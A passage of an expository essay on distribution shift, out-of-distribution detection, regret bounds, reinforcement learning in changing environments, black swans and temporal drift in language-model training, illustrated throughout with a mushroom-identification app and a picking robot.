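| Label shift | $P(y)$, how common each answer is | $P(x\mid y)$, what each species looks like | The chanterelle's poisonous lookalike has a good year |
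| Concept shift | $P(y\mid x)$ | Nothing in particular | Toxicologists discover that a species people have long eaten damages the kidneys |

The remedy depends on the kind of shift. Suppose the training photographs show nine chanterelles for every lookalike, and a blurred photograph is equally typical of both. The app rightly gives chanterelle a probability of 90%. If lookalikes become as common as chanterelles, the correct probability falls to 50%. A company that learns the new proportions can correct the app without labelling any new photographs, since both species look the same as before. But after the toxicologists' discovery, someone has to change the labels. Zhao warns that people often name a shift without checking that the part they assume is stable has stayed the same.

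The fungus from another continent does not fit well into any of these categories. Its arrival could be called a label shift in which a species' probability rises from zero, but the remedy for label shift requires knowing what each species looks like, and the company has no photographs of this one.

### Moving to a new forest

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, asked when a model trained in one setting, the source, will work in another, the target. One of their examples is a spam filter that learns from many people's email and then has to work for a new user. For classifiers that give yes-or-no answers, they proved that every rule *h* in a given set satisfies

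$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d(S,T) + \lambda$$

where $\varepsilon_S$ and $\varepsilon_T$ are the errors in the source and the target. The divergence *d*(*S*,*T*) depends on how often rules disagree with each other. For any two rules in the set, one can compare how often they disagree in the source with how often they disagree in the target, and half the divergence is the largest such difference. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single rule achieves.

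The proof compares *h* with *h*\*, the rule that achieves λ. *h* can be wrong in the target only where *h*\* is wrong or the two disagree. They disagree at most ½*d* more often in the target than in the source, where they can disagree only if at least one of them is wrong. Adding these terms gives the bound. If the app's error is 3% at home, half the divergence is 5 points and λ is 4 points, its error in the new forest is at most 12%.

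The company can estimate the source error before launch from its own labelled photographs. To estimate the divergence, it needs photographs from the new forest, but they don't have to be labelled. Ben-David and colleagues suggest training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs, because the harder this is, the smaller the divergence. But nobody can do this for a forest that will exist only after next year's timber shipment. The third term, λ, depends on the correct labels for the target inputs, which the company doesn't have. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) calls λ "nonestimable".

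Under concept shift, this last term, λ, can be large even when the divergence is zero. Suppose the toxicologists' discovery affects a species that makes up 20% of the photographs. Users send in the same photographs as before, so the divergence is zero and monitoring the photographs wouldn't detect the change. Any rule must be wrong about that species either before the discovery or after it, so λ is at least 20 points. If some rule makes no other mistakes, the bound for an app with a 3% source error is 23%, and the app's actual error after the discovery is between 17% and 23%.

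A few labelled photographs from the target help a great deal. Ben-David and colleagues also show how to weight a small target sample against a large source sample, giving the source less weight the more the two differ. Their theory allows the source and target to have different distributions, but it still assumes that each distribution is fixed and that examples are drawn from it independently.

No bound of this kind can help with inputs that never occur in the source. Zhao gives a short proof. Suppose the same new fungus arrives in two possible futures, edible in one and deadly in the other. The training photographs are identical in both, so a company that learns only from them will build the same app. Its answer about the fungus will be wrong in one of the futures. To do better, the company needs an assumption that connects the new fungus to the old ones, for example that relatives of deadly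 species are often deadly.

### Regret

A learner can do without a fixed distribution if it accepts a more modest goal. Suppose a commuter chooses among several routes each morning and finds out in the evening how long each one would have taken. Traffic may follow any pattern. No learning method can guarantee a short journey, since all the routes may be jammed, but a good method can guarantee that the commuter's total travel time will be close to that of the best single route in hindsight. Learning theorists call the difference between the two totals regret.

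Raginsky and Nedić (2013), in *Online Discrete Optimization in Social Networks in the Presence of Knightian Uncertainty*, use regret to model learning under Knightian shocks. They borrow the economist Truman Bewley's idea of an environment where sharp changes interrupt stable periods and an agent can't anticipate how often the changes will come or what they will be. Unlike an ideal Bayesian, who has assigned a probability to every contingency beforehand, Bewley's agent can be surprised. It tends to stick to a default until there is a strong reason to leave it.

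In the formal model, an agent has a finite set of actions and a default probability $\mu_0(x)$ of taking each action *x*. In every round *t*, it chooses a probability distribution $\pi_t$ over the actions, draws one, and then learns what each action would have cost. Its loss is

$$\ell_t(\pi_t) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_t}[f_t(x)] + D(\pi_t\,\|\,\mu_0)$$

where $f_t(x)$ is the cost of action *x*, *D* measures how far the agent departs from its default, and β is the weight it puts on costs. Regret after *T* rounds is the agent's total loss minus that of the best unchanging distribution:

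$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(\pi_t) - \min_{\pi}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(\pi)$$

The agent starts from its default in each round and shifts probability towards the actions with the lowest average cost so far. If costs lie between −1 and 1, its regret is at most $2\beta^2\ln(T+1) + \ln(1/\theta)$, where θ is the smallest default probability. With β = 1 and four actions equally likely by default, the bound is about 15 after 1,000 rounds and 29 after a million, so regret per round falls almost to zero. Raginsky and Nedić's main result concerns a network of agents who see only their own costs and their neighbours' actions. If the agents do not react too strongly to costs, the network's regret still grows slowly, with the square of ln *T*.

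This works without assigning probabilities to the shocks. But the agent knows all its possible actions from the start, the loss from each action stays within known limits, and the environment sets these losses in advance, so nothing the agent does can change them. A shock can increase the loss from a familiar action, but it can't introduce a kind of harm outside the model. The model therefore covers Knightian uncertainty about odds, but not unknown unknowns.

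A strategy that never changes is also a low standard in a changing world. Suppose route A has no delays for 500 days and a one-minute delay on each of the next 500, while route B does the opposite. Either route adds up to 500 minutes of delay. A commuter who picks a route by coin toss every morning also expects 500 minutes of delay and so has no expected regret, although switching from A to B after day 500 would have avoided every delay.

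Learning theorists therefore also compare learners with strategies that may change a limited number of times. For 1,000 days and two routes, there are 2,000 plans with at most one switch. When each day's loss lies between 0 and 1, a standard method for choosing among *N* options has an expected regret, or excess loss over the best option, of at most $\sqrt{T\ln N/2}$ after *T* days. A commuter who treats each plan as an option will therefore have an expected regret of at most about 62. If the plans may switch every day, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of them and the bound rises to 589, which is worse than the bound of 500 for tossing a coin each day. Even without a fixed distribution, the learner still needs a world in which some simple plan does well for long stretches.

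A learner can also have low regret and still do serious harm. If all the rules available to a mushroom app classify the new fungus as edible, the app can poison everyone who follows its advice and still have zero regret. Regret also adds up mistakes as if people always survived them. A forager who tries ten unfamiliar species over 1,000 meals makes at most ten mistakes, or 0.01 per meal if each counts as 1, but the first mistake could be fatal.

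*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) points out that nearly all learning theory assumes that no single mistake does too much harm. Most algorithms that learn during use essentially try everything to see what works, which makes sense only if catastrophe is impossible. The paper proposes giving a high-stakes system a supervisor it can ask for help, which requires the system to recognize when to ask.

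### Recognizing something new

Researchers call this task out-of-distribution detection or, when there are several known classes, open-set recognition. The system must classify inputs of known kinds and flag everything else. A simple method is to flag an input when the classifier's highest class probability is low. This often fails, because the probabilities only compare the known classes with one another. A classifier computes a raw score for each class, then converts the scores into probabilities that depend only on the differences between them. If it scores one photograph 12 for chanterelle and 4 for lookalike, and another 2 and −6, it gives chanterelle a probability of 99.97% both times, even though the second photograph may well show neither species.

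One alternative, the energy score, keeps the information about how high the scores are. It is the negative logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the scores:

$$E(x) = -\ln\sum_k e^{z_k(x)}$$

This gives about −12 for the first photograph and −2 for the second, so a detector that flags scores above −5 would catch only the second. But Zhao notes that choosing the threshold requires representative test data. A threshold that works well for photographs of toadstool-shaped lamps may be useless for a new species of *Amanita*.

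In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues investigated whether a detector could have a guarantee like the one for ordinary classification. Their learner trains only on known kinds and is then tested on a mixture of known and unknown kinds in unknown proportions. They call detection learnable if some algorithm gets as close as desired to the best available rule as training data grows, at a rate that holds for every distribution under consideration. If every distribution is allowed, detection is not learnable for any set of rules that offers more than one way of separating known from unknown.

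The problem is that new and known species can overlap in appearance. Suppose the new fungus looks exactly like a chanterelle in photographs. The best rule is to call them all chanterelles if 10% of such photographs show the new fungus, and to flag them all if 90% do. The training photographs are the same in both cases, so the app can't learn from them which rule to follow.

Fang and colleagues found that detection can be unlearnable even without overlap. For standard fully connected neural networks, detection in this setting is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Roughly speaking, enough training data would then cover nearly every way the known species can look, and the detector could flag anything else. Digital photographs are finite in number, but even a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels has about 10²⁴⁰⁸² possible forms.

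These results rule out a detector that works everywhere, but not detectors for particular purposes. Fang and colleagues also prove that detection can be learned under narrower conditions, such as when unknown images differ clearly from known ones in both content and style. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, call the existing theory highly pessimistic because detection works reasonably well in practice. They show that several of the negative results become positive if the amount of training data needed may vary from case to case. Even so, a company in this position would not know beforehand how many photographs are enough.

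A system can also monitor a whole stream of data for signs that its source has changed. Choi, Shook and Dubrawski (2026), in *Non-Stationarity in the Embedding Space of Time Series Foundation Models*, tested whether three foundation models for time series represent such changes internally. They generated series of 128 values that were either stationary or contained a jump in the average, a change in variability or a steady trend. A simple classifier then used the models' representations to identify the type of each series. Strong changes were easy to recognize, even from summary statistics. Performance declined gradually as the changes became weaker, and in one model's representations, jumps in the average soon looked like stationary series. The classifier had trained on labelled examples of all four types, so the experiment shows how well it can use these representations to recognize kinds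 of change that someone has already thought of.

### What to do about an unfamiliar mushroom

Lehman and colleagues imagine a mushroom-eating agent whose network has learned a boundary between edible and deadly mushrooms. In an unchanging forest, the agent could rely on that boundary, for the reasons behind the 3-point guarantee. It can't rely on it for an unknown variety, which may have gone unrecorded, come from a slightly different ecosystem, or recently evolved or been bred.

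Resemblance to edible mushrooms is a poor guide here because the decision depends much more on how bad a mistake would be than on which side of the boundary the mushroom falls. Suppose the features suggest a 95% chance that the mushroom is edible, a meal gains 1 point and a fatal poisoning loses 10,000. The expected value of eating it is about −499 points, and even at a 99.9% chance it is about −9.

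This case is easier than Lehman and colleagues suggest. A designer can add a novelty detector and program the app never to recommend a mushroom that the detector flags. If the new variety matches an edible one in cap size and thickness, the detector will miss it, but another feature, such as smell, might distinguish the two. The rule works because a forager loses very little by leaving a mushroom alone, and because people already know that unfamiliar mushrooms can kill.

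Now suppose a doctor uses the same app on a photograph of a mushroom that a patient has already eaten. The novelty score is the same, but refusing to answer is no longer safe. The doctor needs to know which toxins the mushroom might contain, and may have to start treatment before anyone identifies it. Zhao describes a similar problem with a medical classifier that declines to judge any image from a new scanner. It makes few mistakes on the images it accepts, but is useless to the hospital that bought the scanner. Lehman and colleagues still consider open-set recognition a promising starting point.

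Asking a supervisor is a more general response, since the forager, the doctor and the hospital could all do it. It works only if the system notices that something is new and reaches someone who knows more in time to act.

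## How reinforcement learning fixes the world, and attempts to relax it

The mushroom app's answer has no effect on the next photograph, but in reinforcement learning, an agent's actions change the situations it meets later. Researchers therefore have to model how the world responds to actions, and they usually assume it always responds the same way.

### The Markov decision process

Suppose a company builds a robot that picks mushrooms in a forest. The standard model for such a problem is the Markov decision process, which has five parts:

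- a set of states, such as the robot's position, its battery charge and what grows in front of it
- a set of actions, such as moving, picking or returning to the charger
- transition probabilities $P(s'\mid s,a)$, the chance that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s'*
- a reward function $R(s,a)$, for example 1 point for an edible mushroom and −10 for a poisonous one
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which reduces the weight of later rewards

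"Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, and not on how the agent got there. If the robot sees only part of the state, the model is called a partially observable Markov decision process. In both versions, *P* and *R* normally stay the same forever. The agent looks for the policy π with the highest expected discounted return:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R_{t+1}\right]$$

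*Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) explains discounting as a chance that the process stops after each step. The process continues with probability γ, so with γ = 0.99 it lasts 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 steps on average, which the paper calls the effective horizon.

The model works very well where its assumptions hold. Gazi and colleagues give the example of an agent that beat champion human drivers at the racing game Gran Turismo. Its developers trained it entirely in simulation, against varied opponents, and then used it without further learning. Opponents differed from race to race, but the physics, controls and scoring stayed the same. An app that decides when to send people health advice fits these assumptions much less well. Its users' needs change, health technology changes within a few years, and badly timed messages may lead people to delete the app.

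### What the model leaves out

Lehman and colleagues argue that developers train agents as if every problem were like the racing game, where the world is the same in training and in use. A robot trained and tested in the same simulated forest can score well by memorizing where the streams are. Lehman and colleagues compare this to training on the test set, and think it helps explain why many trained agents are fragile.

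Discounting gives distant events very little weight. With γ = 0.99, a reward 500 steps away counts for about 0.7% of its value, and one 1,000 steps away for 0.004%. The robot would therefore accept a loss of 10,000 points 1,000 steps from now to gain one point immediately. Developers can raise γ, but a robot that makes one decision a minute would need a γ of about 0.9999987 for a loss a year away to keep half its weight. Values that close to 1 make returns more variable and slow down learning. Regardless of γ, the robot would also struggle to work out which of half a million actions caused the loss.

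Some algorithms avoid discounting by maximizing the average reward per step over unlimited time. Their theory often assumes ergodicity, which, as Lehman and colleagues point out, implies that the agent can recover from every mistake. Without that assumption, the average can fail to distinguish good policies from bad ones. If a robot can fall into a ravine and stay there, earning nothing, every policy with a constant daily chance of falling has a long-run average of zero. A policy that keeps the robot out of the ravine for a century on average then scores the same as one that keeps it out for a week.

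Expected values can mislead. Run and Ding (2026) warn in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* that an average over many hypothetical runs can differ from what a single agent experiences over time. Suppose an agent stakes all its money in every round, and gains 50% or loses 40% with equal probability. Averaged over many runs, its money grows by 5% per round. But one gain and one loss leave the agent with 90% of what it had, so after 50 of each it has about 0.5% of its original money.

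Developers also divide training into episodes, such as one trip from the charger and back, and reset the simulator after each. Lehman and colleagues describe a robot that finishes its task slightly faster by wearing out its motors. If a shortcut uses up 1/500 of a motor's life but every simulated trip starts with new motors, training rewards the shortcut every time, and the real robot breaks down after 500 trips. Small risks add up in the same way. A 1% chance of getting stuck may be acceptable on one trip, but over 100 trips the chance of getting stuck at least once is 63%.

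Many algorithms also ignore when an experience happened. They store past experiences and learn from random batches that mix old and new. Suppose the robot has visited a patch of mushrooms 1,000 times. The first 950 visits earned 1 point each, then a nearby factory contaminated the soil and the last 50 lost 10 points each. The average is still +0.45, so a robot that weights all visits equally will keep picking there. A single accident can also come up too rarely in training. If the memory holds a million experiences and each batch contains 32, a particular accident appears in about one batch in 31,000. A child, by contrast, learns not to touch a hot stove after doing it once. Researchers have built agents that recall specific past episodes, but Lehman and colleagues note that designers usually have to decide what such an agent stores and when it recalls it.

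Finally, maximizing expected return ignores how widely outcomes vary. Lehman and colleagues compare two taxis that both take 40 minutes on average, but one varies by 5 minutes either way and the other by 20. Methods for safe reinforcement learning can penalize variance or optimize for the worst case, but they calculate both from the situations the designer has modelled. If the simulator includes rain but no forest fires, the calculated worst case leaves out fires. These calculations also usually cover a single agent, so they miss the possibility that many copies of one policy fail together.

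A defender of the Markov decision process can reply that its state could include all these things, such as the date, the wear on the motors and the contaminated soil. Gazi and colleagues point out that the state can always contain the agent's entire history, which makes any process Markov. But a robot whose state includes its whole history never visits the same state twice, so it can learn only by assuming that some histories resemble others. The criticisms therefore apply to the simplified models that researchers use in practice to make learning possible. Lehman and colleagues accept that researchers keep relaxing these models, but say that nearly every relaxation still requires someone to specify numerically, in advance, how the world may vary.

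### Preparing for variation in advance

That is true of three of the four main approaches.

| Approach | What the designer supplies | What the agent learns | Who must foresee the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust reinforcement learning | Ranges for transition probabilities, rewards or sensor noise | One policy that holds up across the ranges | The designer, who sets the ranges |
| Domain randomization | A simulator with adjustable settings | One policy that works under randomly chosen settings | The designer, who decides what the simulator can vary |
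| Meta-reinforcement learning | A distribution of training tasks | How to use early experience to do well on a new task | The designer, who chooses the tasks |
| Continual reinforcement learning | A reward signal that continues during use | A policy that keeps changing | Nobody has to list the changes, but the reward must stay meaningful and the agent must survive its mistakes |

Robust reinforcement learning is closely related to the maxmin rule for choosing bets. Suppose a robot can take a steep path, where it slips with a probability somewhere between 5% and 20%. A trip earns 10 points without a slip and loses 40 with one, so its expected value is between 7.5 and 0. A flat path always earns 5. A robot that optimizes for the worst case takes the flat path, which protects it against every slip rate in the range. But this doesn't prepare it for a farmer who starts keeping guard dogs beside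 the flat path. Lehman and colleagues object that most such methods in effect substitute added noise for changes in kind, such as a new type of actor.

Noise can still help with such changes by accident. A robot trained with unreliable battery readings will probably keep some charge in reserve, which will be useful if dogs force it to take a detour. An aircraft's spare fuel provides the same benefit, but the robot gets it only if the designer happened to choose noise that makes keeping a reserve worthwhile.

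Robotics developers often train policies in simulation because real attempts are slow and can break the robot. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, list reasons why these policies then fail on real machines: friction and mass are hard to measure, rendered images differ from camera images, sensors respond with a delay, and parts wear out. Developers commonly use domain randomization, which varies such settings at random during training so that the policy does not depend on any exact value. Behdin and colleagues cite a grasping robot that needed 5,000 real attempts instead of 580,000 thanks to a method for moving from simulation to reality. But training with varied wheel friction does not prepare a robot to lose a wheel, unless someone builds a simulator in which wheels can come off.

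Lehman and colleagues suggest asking a language model to think of rare but realistic situations and write them into the simulator's code, so that the designer doesn't have to imagine every one. They acknowledge that this is still an anticipate-and-train approach, in which a language model does some of the anticipating.

Run and Ding add that success under domain randomization doesn't show that an agent can cope with change while it is working. Developers typically choose the settings at the start of an episode and keep them fixed until the end. An agent may do well in every new forest and still fail if the forest changes halfway through a trip.

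Meta-reinforcement learning seems better suited to surprises, because researchers often describe it as "learning how to learn". An agent trains on many tasks, without being told which one it faces, and has to work this out from its early experience. Run and Ding describe the ideal calculation as Bayesian. If ξ is the hidden task and *p*(ξ) its share of the training tasks, the agent's belief after a series of outcomes is

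$$b(\xi) \propto p(\xi)\prod_i P_\xi(\text{outcome}_i)$$

Suppose the robot trains in two types of forest, in equal numbers. In type A, 90% of birches and 20% of pines have mushrooms under them. In type B, the percentages are swapped. If the robot finds mushrooms under the first birch it checks, the probability of type A rises from 50% to 82%, and finding them under a second birch raises it to 95%. The robot then carries out the routine it has practised in thousands of type A forests, so nothing in the training requires it to work out a new one. Lehman and colleagues argue that optimal behaviour in meta-reinforcement learning usually works this way, with the agent taking actions that identify a familiar task and then applying a solution it already knows.

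Now suppose the robot arrives in a forest where mushrooms grow only on imported timber. It finds nothing under the first birch and nothing under the first pine. The probability of this is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 in type A and 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 in type B, so the robot is back at 50% for each type. A hundred more empty trees of each kind would leave it there, because it gave zero probability to any other type of forest from the start.

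A real neural network doesn't have to follow this calculation, and it might start searching elsewhere after enough failures. Lehman and colleagues call their account a caricature. Training on a much wider range of tasks could also make general search habits worthwhile. But the agent would learn those habits only if its training tasks rewarded them, so the result still depends on how well the designer chose the tasks.

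### Agents that never stop learning

Behdin and colleagues want developers to stop freezing agents after training. They use a definition by David Abel and colleagues, under which a problem calls for continual reinforcement learning if the best agents never stop learning. Draughts doesn't meet this definition, because a program provably solved the game in 2007 and further learning can't improve its results. They argue that many other problems do meet it, for four reasons. An agent's own actions change its environment, as when a recommendation system alters its users' tastes. The environment also changes for outside reasons, people change the agent's goals, and situations arise that never occurred in training.

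Behdin and colleagues replace the Markov decision process with a "history process", in which the next observation may depend on the entire past. The agent can't reset the world or return to exactly the same situation. This removes the self-contained episodes and unchanging environment that Lehman and colleagues criticize, without requiring a list of possible changes. However, most proofs that learning algorithms converge to good policies need the Markov property. Behdin and colleagues acknowledge that researchers will have to find out which weaker guarantees still hold.

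The practical difference can be as small as how an agent updates an average. Suppose the robot keeps an estimate *v* of what the contaminated patch is worth, and adjusts it after each visit with reward *r*:

$$v \leftarrow v + \alpha(r - v)$$

If the step size α is one divided by the number of visits, *v* is the plain average of all rewards and gradually settles. After 950 good visits, the robot needs 96 bad ones before the estimate falls below zero. If α stays at 0.1, recent visits always count more, and a single bad visit lowers the estimate from 1 to −0.1. But one bad mushroom lowers it that far even if the patch is still good. Behdin and colleagues cite an experiment by Abel and colleagues in which the environment kept switching, and an agent with a fixed step size consistently did better than one whose learning settled.

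They also describe two commercial systems. Cursor Tab, which suggests edits to programmers, handles over 400 million requests a day and collects new user feedback for its next update every one and a half to two hours. With this method it showed 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. In 2021 the ride-hailing company Lyft introduced a system that keeps learning how to match drivers with passengers. It let drivers complete millions more rides a year and earned more than $30 million in extra annual revenue.

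These results show that continual learning can work on a large scale, but not how much of the gain came from continuing to learn rather than from learning from real users at all. In both systems, feedback also arrives quickly and mistakes do little harm. A programmer can ignore a bad suggestion, and a poor match delays a passenger by a few minutes.

Behdin and colleagues limit their claim to agents that keep receiving a trustworthy reward signal. A robot vacuum cleaner can get one in a test facility, but in a home it gets feedback only occasionally. The company that makes the mushroom robot might use sales as the reward. If a new fungus sells well but damages people's kidneys weeks later, continual learning will make the robot better at finding it. To avoid this, someone has to realize that sales are not a sufficient reward, though they don't have to predict the fungus itself.

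Fixed policies also have a safety advantage, because developers can test them thoroughly before release. Behdin and colleagues argue that a fixed policy becomes less safe as the world changes, and that retraining it depends on people noticing the change in time. They recommend monitoring the agent during use and keeping a fallback policy ready. This is reasonable when problems build up slowly enough for monitors to catch them, but it helps much less when the first mistake does serious harm, such as when a robot mishandles a new fungus and poisons someone.

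### The big world hypothesis

Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton gave a more fundamental argument for continual learning in 2024, the big world hypothesis. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (Rafiee and Sutton, 2026) summarizes it as the claim that the world is orders of magnitude larger than any agent in it, so it looks ever-changing to the agent.

A robot with limited memory can do better by continuing to change its behaviour, even if its forest is stationary (never changes). In one such forest, each mushroom under a birch is worth 1 point in the north and −1 point in the south. The robot passes 100 birches in the north, then 100 in the south, and so on. Its memory is too small to store a map, but after each tree it learns whether picking would have been right. It earns nothing overall if it always picks or never picks. If it instead does whatever would have been right at the previous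 birch, it makes only one mistake each time it crosses between regions, and earns 98 points per 200 trees.

A robot with enough memory for a map could earn 100 points with a fixed policy, so it wouldn't need continual learning. But *The World Is Bigger! a Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* argues that larger models won't eventually make continual learning unnecessary, because an agent is part of its environment and is therefore limited whatever its capacity. Infra-Bayesians similarly say that no learner can have an exact hypothesis about a world that contains the learner.

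The big world hypothesis supports Lehman and colleagues' view that training cannot cover everything. But it also suggests that reinforcement learning already has a suitable response, which is to keep adapting. This response is convincing for changes that an agent can experience and survive. In the contaminated patch, adapting reduces the number of bad visits from 96 to one. Lehman and colleagues are also concerned with that one visit, which adapting afterwards cannot prevent.

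### Favouring recent experience

In in-context reinforcement learning, the network's parameters stay fixed after training, but the agent can still adapt to change because its input includes a record of its recent actions and rewards. Language models can adapt to examples in a prompt in a similar way. Run and Ding's survey of this research, published in July 2026, focuses on what happens when part of the record is out of date. An old experience may still be useful, may be misleading, or may be misleading now but useful again later.

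They warn that agents trained on unchanging tasks may pass tests with changing tasks simply by favouring recent data. Suppose mushrooms grow under birches in August and under pines in October. A robot that considers only its last 20 finds will soon switch from birches to pines, so it will look highly adaptable in a test that ends in October. But the following August, it will have to discover the birches again. A robot that gives all its experience equal weight may keep searching under birches well into October.

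Run and Ding therefore recommend testing every memory method on one case where the agent should discard old experience and another where it should recover it. They also suggest shuffling the record, inserting outdated experiences and removing the rewards received after the change. Training needs similar cases, because if every training record describes a single unchanging task, nothing teaches the agent that evidence can become outdated.

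Favouring recent data is a sensible rule for changes that don't reverse, such as the contamination, and it doesn't require anyone to know beforehand what will change. But an agent that passes a test this way has not shown that it can work out what changed. Even an agent that passes both of Run and Ding's cases has shown only that it can return to a season it already knows. A test of its response to unknown unknowns would also have to include a season unlike the ones it knows.

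### Black swans in a world that stays the same

All these approaches treat change as the main danger. *A Black Swan Hypothesis* (Lee, Park et al., 2024) argues that rare disasters can also surprise an agent in a completely static environment if the agent misperceives it. The paper defines such a black swan as a state-action pair that has a small but nonzero probability, that the agent perceives as impossible, and whose loss the agent greatly underestimates.

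Suppose the mushroom robot can reach a good patch by crossing an old bridge. A crossing earns 5 points, but one time in 1,000 the bridge collapses and the company loses a robot, a penalty of 10,000 points. On average, crossing is worth about −5 points. However, the engineers delete any recording that ends abruptly, because they assume a sensor failed. The remaining data contain only successful crossings, so the robot estimates the value of crossing at +5.

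More data won't correct this. Lee and colleagues distinguish the real world, the world as the agent perceives it, and the agent's estimate of that perceived world. They prove that the estimate converges on the perceived world as the agent gathers experience, but that under certain conditions a gap remains between the perceived and real worlds. After a million crossings, the robot would be extremely confident in its +5. The gap's minimum size grows with the probability of the black swans and with how far the agent underestimates the harm they do.

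Lee and colleagues show that wrong perceptions do not always lead to wrong decisions. In a one-step problem, the distortions they consider leave the best action unchanged because they keep the rewards in the same order. The same holds if there are only two states. With three states and two steps, a distorted view of the probabilities can change the best policy.

*Position* (2025), a paper calling for AI safety methods that benefit from shocks, concludes from these theorems that black swans are inevitable in any sufficiently rich environment. That goes too far, since the three-state theorem proves this only for some environments. But the paper is right that fine-tuning on known data won't help while a model still treats the rare states as impossible.

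Lee and colleagues' main real-world example is the bank Lehman Brothers, which collapsed within 72 hours in 2008. They argue that only investors' perceptions changed in that time, and they cite as evidence an official measure of the bank's capacity to absorb losses, which stayed at 11.7%. Lehman is a weak example of a static environment, since the bank had been reporting heavy losses for months and the whole financial system was under strain.

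The usual ways of making an agent cautious don't solve the problem. In the edited recordings, crossing the bridge has no variance and a worst case of +5, so it passes any test based on them. Designers could instead include every disaster they can imagine, but a robot that considers every path potentially fatal will never move. Lee and colleagues warn that optimizing for the worst case then becomes far too conservative.

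Lee and colleagues propose correcting the agent's perception instead, and doing so more often where black swans are more frequent, but they leave developing a method to future work. In this case, someone would have to look at the deleted recordings. After 3,000 crossings, there is a 95% chance that at least one recording shows a collapse. Lee and colleagues' theory explains why an outcome the agent has never thought of does harm, but it doesn't provide a way to discover one. It handles such an outcome by adding it to the list of states with a perceived probability of zero, which only someone who already knows about the outcome can do.

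Behdin and colleagues list black swans as one reason for agents to keep learning. But a robot that kept learning from the edited recordings would still use the bridge.

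## How language-model training handles time

A language model is trained on far broader experience than a mushroom robot, because people have written about most of the forests, fungi and bridges it might have to deal with. Its developers still anticipate situations and train for them, as the robot's developers do. They pool documents from many years, shuffle them, and train a network to predict the next token. In post-training, they train it to give answers that people prefer. They then freeze its parameters, or weights, and release it, while the world keeps changing.

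### Pooling and shuffling

Pretraining minimizes the average next-token loss over *N* tokens:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The formula does not depend on when the document was written. Shuffling also makes every batch resemble a fresh draw from one fixed distribution, as the i.i.d. assumption requires. *The Order Is The Message* (2026) argues that machine learning took this practice from classical statistics, where it makes proofs easier, and that it destroys the temporal structure that helps children learn.

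Web text has no fixed distribution. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) examined three pretraining collections, the longest of which runs from 2013 to 2025. In all three, documents became longer and easier to compress, and the mix of topics moved steadily away from that of 2013. Some of this reflects changes in how the text was collected rather than in the world. Common Crawl, the web archive behind all three collections, widened its coverage in 2017, and the mix of topics changed sharply that year. In the two collections that extend past 2022, the estimated share of AI-written text was flat until ChatGPT's release that November and then rose steeply, so language models are probably changing the text that later models learn from.

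Thomas and colleagues also trained a small model on each year's text alone and tested it on the other years. Because some years are harder to predict than others, they subtracted the loss of a model trained on the test year itself. The remaining loss grew with the gap between the two years. It grew faster when the model had to predict later text, as developers always need it to, than when it had to predict earlier text.

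Pooling also mixes old answers with new ones. Suppose toxicologists discover that a mushroom people have long eaten damages the kidneys. If 900 passages in the corpus call it edible and 100 newer ones call it poisonous, the loss is lowest when the model gives "edible" a probability of 90%, even though every recent source disagrees. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) mentions a similar problem, in which a standard model may merge different presidencies into one blurred representation.

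Starting every passage with its year can solve this. The model can then learn to predict "edible" for years before the discovery and "poisonous" for later ones, which reduces its uncertainty about the word from 0.47 bits to zero. Zhao and Zhu (2026), in *Specialists Learn Faster*, show that this reduction equals the conditional mutual information between the year and the answer, which is how much the year reveals about the answer once it is clear which fact is in question. The reduction is large in a shuffled corpus because contradictory passages turn up close together, but almost zero in a date-ordered one because neighbouring passages nearly always agree. If the text contains dates, a network therefore benefits more from learning to use them when the corpus is shuffled.

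Zhao and Zhu trained models on dated records of 25,000 invented people, some of whose universities and employers changed between 2000 and 2024. Models that saw the records in shuffled order answered questions about all years well, while those that saw them in date order did well only on the period they had just seen. However, the date-ordered models needed 27% to 58% fewer training steps to learn a new fact. The smallest date-ordered model replaced an old fact in 51 steps, compared with 88 for the shuffled model of the same size. It started 1.27 times further from the new answer, but its first training step had a gradient 2.82 times as large, which more than made up for the distance.

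Shuffling training data preserves knowledge of the past but makes that knowledge slower to revise. Models still retain some information about time. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) estimated a "current year" for 13 models from the way they associate years with verb tenses, and the estimates were on average 0.85 years away from the end of the training data. Developers can preserve more of this information by adding dates to the training text. *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (2021) did this and could then update a model in a thirtieth of the steps that retraining took, with similar results and no loss of older knowledge.

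### New facts and new kinds of thing

*Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a simple definition of when a fact has gone out of date. If $a^*(\varphi,t)$ is the recorded answer to question φ at time *t*, and τ is the model's cutoff, the fact has drifted when

$$a^*(\varphi,\tau) \neq a^*(\varphi,\text{now})$$

A country's future leader is an example of a known unknown. Nobody knows at the training cutoff who will lead the country in five years, but it is clear that the answer may change, so a developer can prepare by having the model look up current office-holders.

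The definition doesn't apply to a fungus that nobody had described by the cutoff, because there is no old answer to go out of date. But the species belongs to a familiar kind, and a model trained on text about fungi can still generate relevant questions about it. The hardest cases are new kinds of thing. Someone living in 1930, for example, could not have asked which programming language to learn. *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that models perform worse on new words, new names and recent facts, but most tests of outdated models cover new facts of familiar kinds.

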